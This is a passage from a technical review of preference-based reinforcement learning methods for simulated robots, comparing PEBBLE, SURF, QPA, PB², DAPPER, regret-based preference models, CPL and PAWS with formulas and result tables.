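Metcalf and colleagues tried two losses for the predictions. The simpler one rewards a high cosine similarity between the predicted and the actual encoding. It has a trivial solution, because a network that gives every observation the same encoding always predicts perfectly. This happened often in Meta-world when the network worked from the robot's numerical readings, which are nearly alike from one step to the next. It did not happen with camera images. The other loss is contrastive, which means that the network has to pick out the real next observation from a set of candidates:

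$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(\hat y, y)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(\hat y, y_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the prediction, $y$ the encoding of the real next observation and $y_k$ the encodings of the candidates. Giving every observation the same encoding no longer helps, because the network could then only guess which candidate is the real one. Metcalf and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.005, which makes the loss sensitive to small differences between observations. A candidate whose similarity to the prediction is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the other's probability.

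### Five methods at equal budgets

Metcalf and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the four methods that build on it without using earlier tasks. They ran each method ten times with a teacher that made no mistakes. Each figure below is the robot's performance divided by that of SAC trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training. A method that learns slowly therefore gets a low figure even if it finishes well. The REED column shows results with the contrastive loss.

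| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
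| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

The paper's main results give 0.31 for REED and 0.83 for Meta-Reward-Net on Quadruped with 50 queries. These two entries are probably swapped, because the abstract and the full results in the appendix give REED 0.83, so the table above switches them back. With that change, REED averages 0.69 over the ten rows, SURF 0.55, Meta-Reward-Net 0.52, and RUNE and PEBBLE 0.46 each.

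RUNE therefore showed no average gain over PEBBLE outside its developers' own tests, and Meta-Reward-Net scored below SURF in most rows. Metcalf and colleagues were proposing a rival to both methods, and they kept the settings from the original papers, which may not suit every task here. They are also concerned that Meta-Reward-Net's policy may bias the reward it learns from, because that reward depends partly on the critic's performance.

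REED's advantage is clearest in locomotion with few labels. Metcalf and colleagues claim that 50 labels with REED match 500 with existing methods. In their results, REED with 50 labels scored higher than PEBBLE with 500 on Quadruped (0.83 to 0.56) but lower on Walker (0.62 to 0.74) and Cheetah (0.70 to 0.86). When the robot learned from camera images, REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500 on all three, although both did very badly on Cheetah.

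In manipulation, SURF did slightly better than REED in three of the four rows, and it isn't clear that learning the dynamics helped. REED also changes the reward network to encode observations and actions separately before combining them. When Metcalf and colleagues tested this layout without the prediction task, it raised PEBBLE from 0.37 to 0.58 on Button Press with 2,500 queries, more than the complete method did, and from 0.17 to 0.36 on Sweep Into with 5,000, compared with 0.34 for the complete method. They concluded that the layout made no meaningful difference, which is true of walking but not of these two tasks.

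Wrong answers from the teacher reduced REED's benefit. On Quadruped with 500 queries, a teacher that answered wrongly 10% of the time lowered REED's figure from 1.10 to 0.64 and PEBBLE's from 0.56 to 0.48. Across a wider set of tasks and query budgets, with both perfect and imperfect teachers, REED averaged 0.68, SURF 0.54 and PEBBLE 0.53, while RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net were slightly below PEBBLE.

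Metcalf and colleagues also froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them, as McKinney and colleagues recommend. They used the simpler of the two losses for this test. New policies did better with REED's rewards than with PEBBLE's. On Quadruped with more than 200 labels, those trained on REED's rewards even learned faster than policies trained on the true reward. On Walker, they usually did slightly worse than the original policy. Knowledge of how the body moves applies to any policy that controls the same body, which may explain why REED's rewards transfer better.

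### Different sources of information

Of the four additions, only pre-training brings in outside information about which behaviour earns reward. This is probably why it saves so many queries, and also why it is the hardest to use, since someone must first have rewards or policies for a family of similar tasks. REED needs only the robot's own experience, which shows what an action will do but not whether anyone wants it. Meta-Reward-Net reuses the teacher's existing answers to check the critic. RUNE changes how the robot explores so that future answers cover behaviour for which the reward networks' predictions are uncertain. In a sense this is the opposite of SURF, which takes its pseudo-labels from the reward model's confident predictions and leaves out the uncertain cases.

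The gains come from different sources, so they might add up. Metcalf and colleagues write that SURF, RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net and REED are complementary and can be combined, but they tested each one separately on top of PEBBLE. Combining MAML with REED would require training for both aims at once, because both methods determine the weights from which the reward network starts learning a new task. Pre-training could also weaken RUNE's bonus if networks trained on the same earlier tasks agree about behaviour that the teacher has not yet judged.

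## 2023 to 2026: choosing which clips to compare

RUNE steers the robot toward behaviour on which its reward networks disagree. Many other methods use the same disagreement to choose queries. Choosing queries this way helped on the four-legged robot, made little difference in simpler walking tasks and in Atari, and did worse than random choice on some of the 2017 tasks. These uneven results are puzzling because the reward model should learn most from the pairs on which the networks disagree most. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reward model may well improve, but often on behaviour that is no longer relevant to the policy.

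### Answers about abandoned behaviour

PEBBLE and its successors choose pairs of clips from stored experience. In the settings Hu and colleagues used for PEBBLE and SURF, the clips could come from the last 100 episodes. In the Control Suite, that is 100,000 steps, during which a robot can completely change how it moves.

Suppose the Walker at first slides on its knees and later learns to take short steps. For a pair of old sliding clips, the three reward networks predict chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the teacher will prefer the first clip, a variance of 0.11. For a pair of recent stepping clips, they predict 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, a variance of 0.007. The program shows the teacher the sliding clips because their variance is higher. The teacher's answer corrects the scores for sliding, but the robot has stopped sliding, so its behaviour hardly changes. An answer about the stepping clips would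 have corrected a smaller error, but that error affects every step the robot now takes.

Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment. They demonstrated it on a task in which a point must cross a square to the opposite corner, using only eight queries about five-step clips. Random choice and ensemble disagreement both tended to pick clips from places the current policy seldom visited. Learning was much faster when the program chose only from recent clips. On Walker and Cheetah, they calculated that the current policy was unlikely to take the actions in the clips PEBBLE chose. Restricting the queries to recent clips raised this likelihood substantially, and the robots' performance rose too.

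They also give a bound on the critic's error:

$$\lVert Q_r^\pi - \hat Q \rVert_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

The left side is the average gap between the critic's estimate $\hat Q$ and the policy's value under the true reward, over the states and actions that the current policy visits. On the right, $\epsilon$ is the reward model's average error over the same states and actions, so reward errors elsewhere don't enter the bound. The other term, $\alpha$, is the error the critic adds in learning from that model. With a discount factor of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 contributes at most 1 to the gap.

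But the bound only concerns the value of the robot's current behavior, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot will discover a very different and better way of moving.

### Asking only about recent clips

Hu and colleagues' remedy, QPA (query-policy alignment), picks random pairs of clips from the last ten episodes. It uses a single reward network, so it can't measure disagreement between networks. Half of each critic training batch also comes from those ten episodes, where the reward model has fresh labels, and half from the whole replay buffer. QPA also borrows SURF's cropping, but makes 20 cropped pairs from each labeled pair instead of one. These changes take about 20 lines of new code.

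A scripted teacher that made no mistakes answered the queries in the main tests. The table shows average final returns, or success rates for the three Meta-world tasks, over five runs.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
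| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

The reduction in queries is clearest in the Walker walking task, where QPA scored 672 with 60 queries and PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. In the manipulation tasks, QPA led PEBBLE by only 5 to 7 percentage points, and the standard deviations were mostly around 40 points, so five runs can't establish a difference. Hu and colleagues also used a window of 30 or 60 episodes for these tasks, instead of ten.

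QPA's advantage comes only partly from its choice of queries. When Hu and colleagues added its parts to PEBBLE one at a time, querying recent clips helped on its own, but the full gain also required training the critic on recent experience. They tested the choice of queries more directly by drawing 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole buffer. Performance on locomotion tasks fell, even though the older clips showed a wider range of behaviour.

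QPA's reward model may be accurate only near the current policy. On some of the harder tasks, the robot at first learned faster with QPA than with SAC trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving once the queries ended. McKinney and colleagues test a finished reward model by training a new policy on it. This test would be hard for QPA because a new policy starts far from the behaviour that the later labels cover.

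Two people on the research team also gave 100 answers for the running Cheetah, not counting pairs they skipped because they found them hard to judge. QPA again learned more from these answers than PEBBLE did. The robot also ran more naturally than under the scripted teacher, where it sometimes rolled over. The written reward counts only forward speed, so the scripted teacher ranks a robot that is lying down but moving forward slightly above one that is standing still.

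### Likelihood in place of age

The age of a clip is only a rough guide to whether it is still relevant. A robot may keep the same gait for 50 episodes, so that old clips stay relevant, or change it within two. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoLiCER, which selects clips by their likelihood under the current policy. Hu and colleagues had earlier used such a likelihood to diagnose the problem.

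Heo and colleagues found that choosing clips close to the current policy's behavior is not enough and can itself cause problems. The answers give guidance about only a small region, the reward model overfits to early feedback, and the estimated values become too high. In the Walker example, early labels might reward any forward movement because the alternative was lying still. Later queries that cover only slight variations of one gait would do little to correct that.

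PoLiCER resets the reward model and its critic at certain points in training, using the critic's outputs to decide when. The teacher's answers remain in storage, so a reset network can fit early and late answers together instead of building on weights shaped by the early ones. Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods in locomotion and manipulation.

### Three policies instead of one

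Two clips from the same recent policy also tend to look alike. Hu and colleagues found that shortening QPA's window to five episodes didn't always help. They suggest the pairs became too similar to be informative. Such pairs are also hard for people to judge.

In *PB²* (2026), Brahim Driss, Alex Davey and Riad Akrour argue that QPA exploits its current reward model too much. Like Akrour's 2011 method, PB² aims for high-scoring but varied behaviour. It trains three policies at once and compares clips from all of them.

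One policy, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for being recognisable. A separate network looks at a state and predicts which of the three policies produced it, and policy $i$ receives

$$r_i(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

where $q(i \mid s)$ is the probability that this network gives to the right policy. With three policies and no way to tell them apart, $q$ is 1/3. In the locomotion tasks $\lambda$ is 0.25, so the extra term is then −0.27. If the policy moves in a way that raises $q$ to 0.9, the term is −0.03. (The program also normalises and clips these values.)

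A policy receives the bonus only while its total learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's, so it can't get the bonus just by moving oddly. After each feedback session, the program copies the anchor's networks into the other two policies and suspends the bonus for about 5,000 steps. All three then adapt to the updated reward before their behavior diverges again.

Driss and colleagues used budgets of 100 to 1,000 queries for locomotion. With a perfect teacher, PB² and QPA performed about equally well. PB² did better when the teacher answered at random whenever the rewards of two clips were within 10% of each other, such as 40 and 37. With this teacher and 100 queries on the Walker walking task, PB² reached about 750, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350.

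This is the best evidence that varied clips matter when a teacher has trouble with close calls, but the teacher is harsher than its description suggests. Driss and colleagues say it follows B-Pref's Equal teacher, which calls close pairs a tie, but theirs guesses instead. Ties had helped PEBBLE. A labeller who could declare a tie or skip the pair would lose less from similar clips, so PB²'s advantage would probably be smaller.

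They also tested very small budgets in two navigation tasks, with five runs each. Higher returns are better.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | PB² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | 4 | −324 | −406 | −211 |
| Open square | 8 | −196 | −235 | −179 |
| Open square | 10 | −165 | −112 | −127 |
| Maze | 8 | 33 | 31 | 19 |
| Maze | 20 | 98 | 111 | 146 |

In one maze run, the first four answers led both QPA and PB² to favour the upper left, which was a dead end. QPA was still there after 20 queries. By the twelfth query, one of PB²'s three policies had found a better route, and comparisons between its clips and those of the other two trained the reward model to score that route higher.

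The open square is almost the same task that Hu and colleagues used to demonstrate misalignment, but here PEBBLE did better than QPA with both four and eight queries. Results varied widely between runs, and the clips were longer, at 20 to 50 steps. Still, the benefit of recent clips is evidently not robust even in the simplest case.

Driss and colleagues found another possible reason why ensemble disagreement has had mixed results. They gave each of the three policies its own reward network and removed the bonus for being recognisable. If the networks had learned different versions of what the teacher might want, the policies should have diverged without the bonus. Instead, the networks turned out very similar, and the system performed much like QPA, which has a single reward network. Disagreement among networks trained on the same answers may be a poor measure of what those answers leave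 uncertain about the teacher's preferences.

The extra variety takes more memory and computation because each policy has its own networks and its own store of experience. On a physical robot, the three policies would have to take turns. Driss and colleagues left out manipulation tasks because these often require 2,000 to 3,000 queries, which they consider unrealistic for a person to answer.

### Pairs a person can tell apart

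Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, explicitly aim for comparisons that are easy to judge. They first measured when people can decide, using simulated walks by ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Five participants each watched 105 pairs of walks next to a reference video, and said which walk was closer to the reference in body height and tilt, or that they couldn't decide. Each answer took about 7 seconds. When the two walks were almost equally far from the reference, participants couldn't decide in about 60% of cases, but they always could when the difference was large. Their choices were right more than 80% of the time, even when the difference was smallest.

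Kadokawa and colleagues used these answers to set the threshold below which a simulated labeller would say "can't decide". That labeller, not the people, answered the queries in the training experiments. It is less capable than the people were, because it never decides below the threshold and they often did. At the middle setting, it can't choose between two walks with the same tilt unless their errors in body height differ by at least 17 cm.

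DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after every ten queries. It then compares walks by the new policy with walks by earlier ones. A second network learns from the "can't decide" answers to predict the chance $D$ that a labeller can judge a pair, and the new policy's reward includes this chance:

$$r = 0.4\,R^H + 0.6\,R^D$$

Here $R^H$ is the learned preference reward and $R^D$ is the average of $D$ over comparisons with earlier policies. So more than half the weight is on walking in a way that a labeller can distinguish from earlier attempts.

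The program also uses $D$ to choose which earlier policy to show, with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha D)$. But Kadokawa and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001, and $D$ lies between 0 and 1, so a pair that anyone could judge is at most 0.1% more likely to be shown than a pair that nobody could. If the program follows the formula as printed, it chooses almost at random, and the benefit must come from how DAPPER trains its policies. A test without $R^D$ supports this, as the method then needed more than three times as many queries with the least discerning labeller.

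The main task was to reach a target body height and tilt, with a limit of 2,000 queries. DAPPER needed hundreds, about a tenth as many as earlier approaches in a comparison that included PEBBLE and SURF. Its lead over a basic single-policy method narrowed as the labeller became more discerning, but remained even when the labeller could judge every pair. Besides making pairs easier to judge, training a new policy from scratch therefore seems to let it reach postures that would take many rounds of small adjustments to the old one.

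DAPPER only partly follows QPA's rule, because it pairs a walk from the newest policy with one from an outdated policy. Every answer is therefore partly a judgement of current behaviour, and the old walk gives the labeller something clearly different to compare it with. PEBBLE, by contrast, can pick two outdated clips. Results from PB² also support including older clips, since the method remained competitive in some tasks when Driss and colleagues let it use them alongside recent ones. Pairing one current clip with one very different clip may thus avoid most of the conflict between relevance and variety, but none of these experiments tests that choice separately.

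QPA needs accurate scores only around its current policy, but DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch in every round, so its reward model has to guide that policy from the start of training. DAPPER's setup makes this easier than it would be in most tasks. The reward model receives at most six features that the researchers chose, such as body height and the timing of the feet. Hand-written constraints, rather than preferences, make the robot walk forward at about 1 metre per second without turning or colliding with anything, so the labels only have to determine the style of walking.

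Each round takes 13 to 14 minutes, nearly all of it spent training in simulation, so a user answering 200 queries would be needed on and off for about four and a half hours. Even at its fastest setting, the basic single-policy method took about twice as long in total as DAPPER because it needed many more rounds.

Kadokawa and colleagues also ran DAPPER's policies on a physical ANYmal. They had trained the policies in simulation to crawl with the body 30 cm above the ground, and transferred them without further tuning. Nobody compared clips of the physical robot. They show the crawl in photographs and video but don't report how closely the robot kept to the target height or gait. The trial is evidence that a policy trained this way can run on a real legged robot, but it didn't test whether a person could teach the robot to crawl.

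## 2022 to 2026: doubts about summed reward, and policies learned without a reward model

Nearly every method so far assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people also consider how good the decisions in a clip were and the situation it ends in.

They give the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds toward the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the first has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

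### The regret of a clip

Knox and colleagues measure the quality of the decisions by their regret, which is how much reward they cost compared with the best possible decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would still collect from state $s$. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_H$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_H)\Big]$$

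The first term is what the robot could have earned from the start of the clip. The bracket adds what it earned during the clip to what it can still earn afterwards. Perfect decisions have zero regret, and any mistake makes the regret positive.

Suppose a car loses 10 points for a crash and 2 for a scrape. The speeding car starts out safe, where $V^*$ is 0. It loses nothing during the clip but ends where a crash is unavoidable and $V^*$ is −10, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 10) = 10. The escaping car starts where a scrape is the best outcome available, so $V^*$ is −2. It loses 2 points during the clip and ends safe, so its regret is −2 − (−2 + 0) = 0.

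The regret model replaces each clip's total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the negative of the clip's regret. The formula then gives a more than 99.9% chance that a person will choose the escaping car, whereas with total rewards it gives an 88% chance that they will choose the speeding car.

The regret model also accounts for an unlucky starting position, which Christiano and colleagues had to tell their labellers to disregard. A fallen robot that gets up as well as it can has zero regret, the same as a robot that runs perfectly.

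When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues judge each action by its expected result:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the best policy. Because $Q^*$ averages over possible outcomes, buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

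If labellers compare total reward rather than regret, their answers may not contain enough information to find the best policy. Suppose a robot can either play safe and score nothing, or gamble with even odds of losing 10 points or winning some other amount. A labeller who compares total rewards without error ranks a win above playing safe and playing safe above a loss, whether a win is worth 9 points or 11, although the gamble is worthwhile only in the second case. A labeller who compares regret ranks both outcomes of the gamble below playing safe if a win is worth 9 points, and above it if a win is worth 11.

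Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret always identify the best policies, but that preferences based on total reward sometimes don't. Occasional labelling errors can help with preferences based on total reward, because a labeller who errs more often on close calls reveals how far apart the rewards are.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find out which model describes people better. The clips showed a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, and some squares had a coin that added 1 point or a roadblock that subtracted 1.

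Participants first learned these rewards as sums of money and practised driving the van. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues dropped the "can't tell" answers, and all answers from anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Because the true rewards were known, both models needed only a scale to be fitted before they could predict people's answers. On answers not used in the fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The models therefore gave people's choices a typical probability of about 54% and 57%. Neither predicts individual answers well, though each "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model, which raises both averages. Among pairs with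 the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

Knox and colleagues also used the answers to learn reward functions. With roughly 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the total-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one, although the regret model's policy was nearly always slightly better. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs solely to help the total-reward model, which did worse than driving at random without them.

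This is good evidence that people consider more than the reward within a clip, but it comes from a small grid on which participants knew the exact value of everything. Someone judging a robot may have no clear idea of the best way to move it. The regret model is hard to use because $V^*$ changes whenever the learned reward changes, and recomputing it means solving the whole task again. Knox and colleagues avoided this by using a linear reward and approximating $V^*$ with a set of policies prepared in advance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that summed reward remains appealing because learning with it is simpler and much research builds on it.

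### Rewards that depend on history

Changyeon Kim, Jongjin Park and colleagues, in *Preference Transformer* (2023), kept a sum of rewards but changed what goes into it. An ordinary reward model scores a step from the current observation and action alone. Their model uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to score a step in the light of everything that happened earlier in the clip. It also gives each step a weight, so the total for a clip becomes

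$$\sum_t w_t \, \hat r(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

The history matters for a task such as watering a plant and then putting the can away. Putting the can down deserves a high score only after the watering, but a model that scores only the current step may give it the same score before and after. The weights can capture what a labeller pays attention to. If people judge clips mainly by how they end, as B-Pref's Myopic teacher does, the network can learn to give the last steps more weight.

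Unlike the regret model, this one doesn't require working out the best policy. But it has to learn from the labels alone which parts of the history matter, and a more flexible model can fit the same labels in more ways.

### From regret to a policy

The regret model turns out to be much easier to use if the program learns a policy directly instead of a reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the advantage of an action, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is the negative of its regret. The regret model then says that a person prefers clip $\sigma^+$ to clip $\sigma^-$ with probability

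$$P[\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s^+_t, a^+_t)}{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s^+_t, a^+_t) + \exp \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s^-_t, a^-_t)}$$

The next step uses a known result about policies that earn a bonus for randomness, like the one in SAC. If $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, the best such policy chooses actions with probability

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

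The advantage can therefore be replaced by the policy's own log-probabilities. Substituting them into the first formula and taking the usual cross-entropy loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\log \frac{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^+_t \mid s^+_t)}{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^+_t \mid s^+_t) + \exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)}$$

This loss contains no reward model and no critic. Training makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the rejected one. Suppose the actions' log-probabilities sum to −20 for the preferred clip and −30 for the other, with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and no discounting. Multiplying by $\alpha$ gives −2 and −3, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31.

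The arbitrary offset of a learned reward also disappears, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state. When the compared segments are one step long and start from the same state, the loss reduces to that of direct preference optimization, a language-model tuning method that Rafailov had helped develop.

When labels are limited, many policies achieve the same loss, including some that favour actions no clip contains. If the sums in the example fall to −30 and −40, the difference stays at 10 and the loss at 0.31, although the policy is now less likely to take the recorded actions. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's sum by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the same fall raises the loss from 0.97 to 1.31, so training favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

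### Contrastive Preference Learning on stored clips

Hejna and colleagues tested the method, CPL, on six Meta-world tasks. They trained a policy for each task until it succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 episodes and cut 64-step clips from them. CPL first trained a new policy to imitate all the clips, then trained it on the comparisons. The robot never practised with the new policy, which learned only from offline data, meaning experience stored in advance.

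The main baseline, P-IQL, fits an ordinary reward model to the answers and then trains a policy on the stored experience with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm. With 10,000 comparisons of 20,000 clips, CPL beat the baselines on five of the six tasks when the robot used numerical readings. It did about as well as P-IQL on most tasks when the robot used camera images.

CPL's lead was larger when the program compared every clip with every other, which for 2,500 clips means about 3.1 million pairs. A person could produce the same ranking by sorting the clips with roughly 25,000 comparisons, but at the speed of the 2017 contractors, those comparisons would still take 21 to 35 hours. CPL also trained faster from images, taking 10.2 hours compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and its networks were smaller, with 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

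A program supplied all these answers by estimating regret from an expert SAC policy. The labels therefore matched CPL's assumptions, much as those from scripted teachers that add up rewards match PEBBLE's. Hejna and colleagues argue that regret-based labels should help P-IQL too. If people answer by regret and a program fits a summed reward to their answers, it learns the advantage and uses it as a reward, the mistake named in the title of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). Hejna and colleagues prove that an advantage learned without error leads to the same best policy as the true reward. Using the advantage also makes training easier, since it immediately indicates whether an action was a good choice. This may help explain why methods based on summed reward have worked with people who probably don't judge that way.

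### Credit for a whole clip

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that learned rewards have a different problem. A label constrains only the total score of a clip, but the policy trains on the score of each step. Suppose an arm fumbles for four steps and grasps a handle on the fifth, and the labels imply a total of 5 points. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 fit that total, but so do five scores of 1. If the reward model learns the second set, it rewards the policy as much for fumbling as for grasping.

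More labels can separate the fumbling from the grasp if the fumbling also appears in clips without the grasp. Until there are enough such labels, a reward model can rank clips correctly while giving misleading scores for single steps. This may be another reason the reward models Tien and colleagues tested predicted choices so accurately but still produced policies that failed.

PAWS learns an advantage function from the answers with the usual Bradley-Terry formula, but uses it only to score whole clips. The policy then imitates the stored clips, giving more weight to those with a higher total advantage $A(\tau)$. It maximises

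$$\sum_{\tau} \sum_{(s_t, a_t) \in \tau} \exp\!\left(\frac{A(\tau)}{\lambda}\right) \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how selective the imitation is. (It has no connection with CPL's $\lambda$.) Taranovic and colleagues choose it through the effective sample size, which estimates how many clips really influence the policy:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i u_i^2}, \qquad u_i = \frac{e^{A(\tau_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{A(\tau_j)/\lambda}}$$

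Here $u_i$ is clip $i$'s share of the total weight. For four clips with advantages of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the effective sample size is 2.1 when $\lambda$ is 1 and 1.3 when $\lambda$ is 0.5. In Meta-world, the program adjusts $\lambda$ until the effective sample size is 10% of the clips.

The tests covered ten Meta-world tasks. The stored clips came from four policies of different skill, and a script answered the preference queries using the best policy's action probabilities. The table shows average success rates over ten runs per task. In these results, PAWS models the advantage with a simple network, though a transformer did about equally well.

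| Method | 50 answers | 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all clips | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS | 50.8% | 78.3% |

With 50 answers, CPL did worse than plain imitation, which ignores the answers. It also did worse than P-IQL at both budgets, though Hejna and colleagues had mostly found the reverse. They had used at least 20 times as many comparisons, and CPL usually improved with more comparisons of each clip. Taranovic and colleagues believe that methods without a reward model struggle with few answers.

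The best test of their argument compared policies trained on the same advantage network's scores for whole clips and for single steps. Average success was lower with single steps, at 40% instead of 51% with 50 answers, and 67% instead of 78% with 500. In another test, they trained an advantage function on 64-step clips and shortened the clips only for policy training. Success fell from 78.2% with the full clips to 75.8% with 32 steps, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8.

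The gap between the two kinds of training was at least as large with 500 answers as with fewer, although Taranovic and colleagues write that the benefit is particularly large when answers are few. They also report that both versions of PAWS beat every baseline on four locomotion tasks, but their results include three exceptions. The largest is on HalfCheetah with 50 answers, where PAWS with the simple network scored 810 and imitation scored 1,019.

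The choice of data also favours PAWS. Each stored clip came from a single policy, so its actions tended to be all fairly good or all fairly bad. PAWS gives every action in a clip the same weight, so it would imitate four clumsy steps as strongly as the grasp that follows them. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that scores for single steps would probably work better if good and bad actions alternated at random. They consider data from policies of different skill more realistic, for example when several people of varying ability steer a robot to collect it.

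### The same methods with human answers

Kim and colleagues asked people about stored runs of two simulated robots, Walker and Hopper, and Hejna and colleagues used the answers to compare three methods. "Mixed" experience combines mediocre and expert runs, while "practice" experience comes from a policy that was still learning. An expert scores 100.

| Stored experience | Human answers | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
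|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, mixed | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, practice | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, mixed | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, practice | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Preference Transformer beat P-IQL on three of the four datasets, which suggests that history and weights can be useful with human answers. Its largest lead, on Hopper's practice runs, is uncertain because the results varied widely. CPL was far ahead on one dataset and far behind on another, Walker's practice runs. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the answers there may not have followed the regret model. According to Kim and colleagues, a single person gave the answers by following rules set in advance. Such answers are weak evidence of how people judge clips without those rules.

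A few hundred answers were too few for CPL in this test, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a network to predict which of two whole clips a person would choose, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. These labels serve a similar purpose to SURF's pseudo-labels. The network isn't a reward model in the usual sense, because it doesn't score single steps.

Taranovic and colleagues asked ten people outside the research team to compare 50 pairs of clips for each of two Meta-world tasks, with no option to call a tie. Each training run used one person's answers.

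| Method | Button Press | Door Open |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all clips | 44.7% | 73.6% |
| CPL | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| P-IQL | 53.2% | 64.0% |
| Preference Transformer | 55.2% | 76.9% |
| PAWS | 56.2% | 86.0% |

On Door Open, PAWS's lead over every method except Preference Transformer held up under a strict correction for multiple comparisons, and its lead over Preference Transformer held up under a milder one. On Button Press, only its lead over imitation held up. Fifty answers take a few minutes to give, so these amounts of feedback are realistic, but they brought fairly small gains. On Door Open, imitating every clip without using the preferences worked better than CPL or P-IQL.

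### Learning without a reward model during practice

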